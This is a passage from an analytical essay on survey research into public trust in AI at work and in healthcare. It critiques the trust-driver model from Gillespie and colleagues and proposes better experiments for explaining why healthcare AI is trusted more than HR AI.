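Comfort was 17 points lower for recruitment than for help with tasks, and 24 points lower for monitoring. People seem uneasy about AI that assesses or watches people, rather than about workplace AI in general. However, each person rated several purposes side by side, which may have made the differences larger.

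The results also fit Gillespie's explanation, because an employee gains from help with a task, while the employer gains most from monitoring. These four purposes make it hard to separate the two explanations. Medical diagnosis provides some evidence, because it is also an assessment of a person, and people trust AI with it more than with any other use in the surveys. People may therefore object less to being assessed by AI than to being assessed for someone else's purposes. A coaching tool that scored employees' work but showed the results only to them would be a better test. If employees were comfortable with it, who benefits would seem to matter more than whether AI is assessing them.

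Gillespie and colleagues found in 2022 that managers trusted AI at work more than other employees did and were more comfortable with it. This fits the explanation, since managers use the output of HR systems while other employees are mostly subject to it. But managers also tend to earn more, and in 2024–25 people with high incomes were about twice as likely as people with low incomes to trust AI across all the uses. The difference between managers' trust in healthcare AI and their trust in HR AI would be more informative than their overall level of trust. If the explanation is right, that difference should be smaller for managers than for other employees.

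A lack of human control doesn't explain the gap between trust in HR AI and healthcare AI well. For managerial decisions, which could include whom to hire, people most often preferred the human to have 75% of the control and the AI 25%, or an even split. But the description of HR AI already left the decision to managers, just as the healthcare description left it to doctors. Human control could explain the gap only if people expected doctors to catch the AI's mistakes more often than managers would.

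### The model of what drives trust

Gillespie's team also used a statistical technique called structural equation modelling to estimate several relationships at once, including how strongly trust is associated with each of four drivers when the other three stay the same. The team ran similar models on the 2022 and 2024–25 data.

| Driver | 2022 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional safeguards and confidence | 0.50 | 0.62 |
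| Perceived benefits | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Perceived risks | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.12 | 0.11 |

If the coefficients are standardised, as is usual when comparing drivers, the 2022 model for trust is

T = 0.50 I + 0.37 B − 0.14 R + 0.12 K + e

where T is trust, I is institutional safeguards and confidence, B is perceived benefits, R is perceived risks and K is knowledge, all measured in standard deviations. The last term, e, covers everything else. Someone who is one standard deviation above another person on perceived benefits, and equal on the other drivers, would on average be 0.37 standard deviations higher on trust.

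The institutional driver is the belief that current laws and safeguards are enough to make AI safe, and that institutions such as governments, companies and hospitals will use AI in the public's interest. It was the strongest driver of trust in both surveys. Perceived risks were weakly related to trust, which Gillespie and colleagues think helps explain why people who worry about AI still use it.

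The institutional driver may be strong partly because of how the team measured it. One 2024–25 item asked whether there are enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with the use of AI. The model's trust measure included perceived trustworthiness, which covers whether AI is safe and secure to use. Answers to two such similar questions are likely to be strongly related.

In the same survey, 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet many of them must have given an opinion on whether the law was adequate. They may have trusted AI first and assumed that the rules were good enough, in which case the model has cause and effect partly backwards. Gillespie and colleagues caution that their models "do not infer causality", although they also describe the drivers as influencing trust.

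### Can the model explain the gap between uses?

The model pools all the use cases, so it mainly explains why some people trust AI more than others. In 2024–25 its drivers accounted for 79% of the variation in trust. The difference between healthcare AI and HR AI accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation among people asked about those two uses. So a model could predict individuals' trust very well without explaining why healthcare AI is the most trusted.

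With the 2022 coefficient of 0.37, perceived benefits would have to differ by roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations between the Healthcare and HR groups to produce the whole gap in trust between healthcare AI and HR AI that year. With a difference that large, a random person from the Healthcare group would expect more benefits than a random person from the HR group about 70% of the time.

Even with about 200 people per use in each country, the team would almost certainly have detected a difference of that size in all 17 countries if it were similar everywhere. But people expected fewer benefits from HR AI in many countries, not all. With the 2024–25 coefficient of 0.23, the required difference is even larger, about 1.1 standard deviations. So if the coefficients are roughly right, perceived benefits probably explain only some of the gap.

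Institutional beliefs would need to differ less, by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations in 2022 and 0.4 in 2024–25. But the 2024–25 question on confidence in institutions asked everyone about the same institutions without mentioning a specific use, so random allocation should make average confidence nearly equal in the four groups. Any difference in the institutional driver would then have to come mostly from the questions on laws and safeguards, which referred to the respondent's own use case.

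Confidence in institutions could still matter more for some uses than for others. If people trust medical AI because they trust those who provide medical care, confidence in healthcare institutions should predict trust more strongly in the Healthcare group than in the HR group. The pooled model cannot show any such difference because it combines the institutions into one driver and the uses into one sample. Running the model separately for each use would be a simple test of Gillespie's explanation, using data her team already has.

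Her team could also add the use case to the model as a driver. If the gap between healthcare and HR disappeared once the model included perceived benefits and safeguards, these beliefs could statistically explain it. This still wouldn't show that the beliefs cause the gap, because the surveys randomly assigned people to descriptions, not to beliefs about benefits.

### Which feature of the description matters?

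The survey's design makes the explanation hard to test because the operator, the data, the main beneficiary and the consequences of a mistake all differ between the healthcare and HR descriptions. The survey shows that these differences together affect trust, but not how much each one contributes.

In 2022, people trusted Recommender AI less than Security AI, even though Recommender AI benefits customers directly and little can go wrong, while Security AI offers most people no personal service. Direct benefit alone therefore predicts the ranking poorly. It might still matter alongside other features, such as how valuable the benefit is or whether a company profits from the data.

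Splitting the trust score into reliance and data sharing also weakens a simple version of Gillespie's explanation. If people trusted healthcare AI because they expected more accurate diagnoses, they should have been especially willing to rely on its output, but in 2022 its lead over HR AI came almost entirely from data sharing. Habit and trust in doctors would explain this better than trust in the AI's output. The 2024–25 figures fit her explanation better, because healthcare probably led on reliance too.

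A better experiment would vary each feature independently. Researchers could describe a system that predicts a person's risk of burnout. The descriptions would vary whether the person's doctor or employer runs the system, whether the results are used to help the person or to cut the organisation's costs, whether the system uses both health and work records or only work records, and whether a mistake has minor or serious consequences. Two versions of each of the four features give 16 descriptions, and each respondent would read one chosen at random.

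Every respondent in such an experiment would count towards the comparison for all four features, which keeps the required sample down. About 4,700 people, less than a third of the 2022 sample, would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations at p below 0.01. It would take about four times as many people to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two effects, for example to test whether the beneficiary matters more when an employer runs the system.

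Some of the descriptions should also have a person make the prediction instead of AI. If people trust a doctor over an employer by the same margin with and without AI, healthcare AI's lead reflects existing trust in doctors and has little to do with the technology. None of Gillespie's four surveys used a design like this, so her explanation is a reasonable interpretation of the gap that the surveys did not test.

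### The same principles, different benefits

Gillespie advises organisations to follow the same principles of trustworthy AI in every use, because people want them everywhere, but to demonstrate the benefits of each use separately. In 2022, between 96% and 99% of people rated each of the principles, which cover areas such as accuracy, privacy, fairness and human oversight, as at least moderately important for their trust. Gillespie and colleagues called this support a "blueprint" for how organisations can design, use and govern AI.

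Near-unanimous answers are less informative than they look, because respondents lose nothing by calling accuracy or privacy important and few would call either unimportant. When almost everyone answers "moderately important" or higher, the results can also hide differences between uses. People might care much more about fairness in hiring than in shopping, but a percentage that combines moderate and extreme importance would barely show it.

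In the 2024–25 survey, respondents instead said whether specific measures would make them more willing to trust the system. On average 83% agreed, from 74% for assurance by an independent third party to 86% for the right to opt out of the system using their data. Respondents were still predicting how they would react. Researchers could test these predictions by describing the same system to two groups and including a safeguard in only one description.

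The two parts of the advice are compatible, because people can want the same protections in medicine and hiring while believing that they have more to gain from AI in medicine. But following the principles everywhere would not necessarily close the gap in trust. If independent audits raised trust in healthcare AI and HR AI equally, the gap would stay the same. It would narrow only if the safeguards raised trust in HR AI more, perhaps because people assume that hospitals already have them and employers don't.

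The same principle can also matter less in one use than in another. A patient who opts out of an AI diagnosis can usually still see a doctor, while a job applicant may worry that opting out will count against them. Telling applicants that HR AI finds the best candidates is unlikely to persuade the ones it rejects. If Gillespie is right that trust depends on direct benefits, an employer would have to offer applicants a benefit of their own, such as a faster decision or useful feedback if they are rejected.
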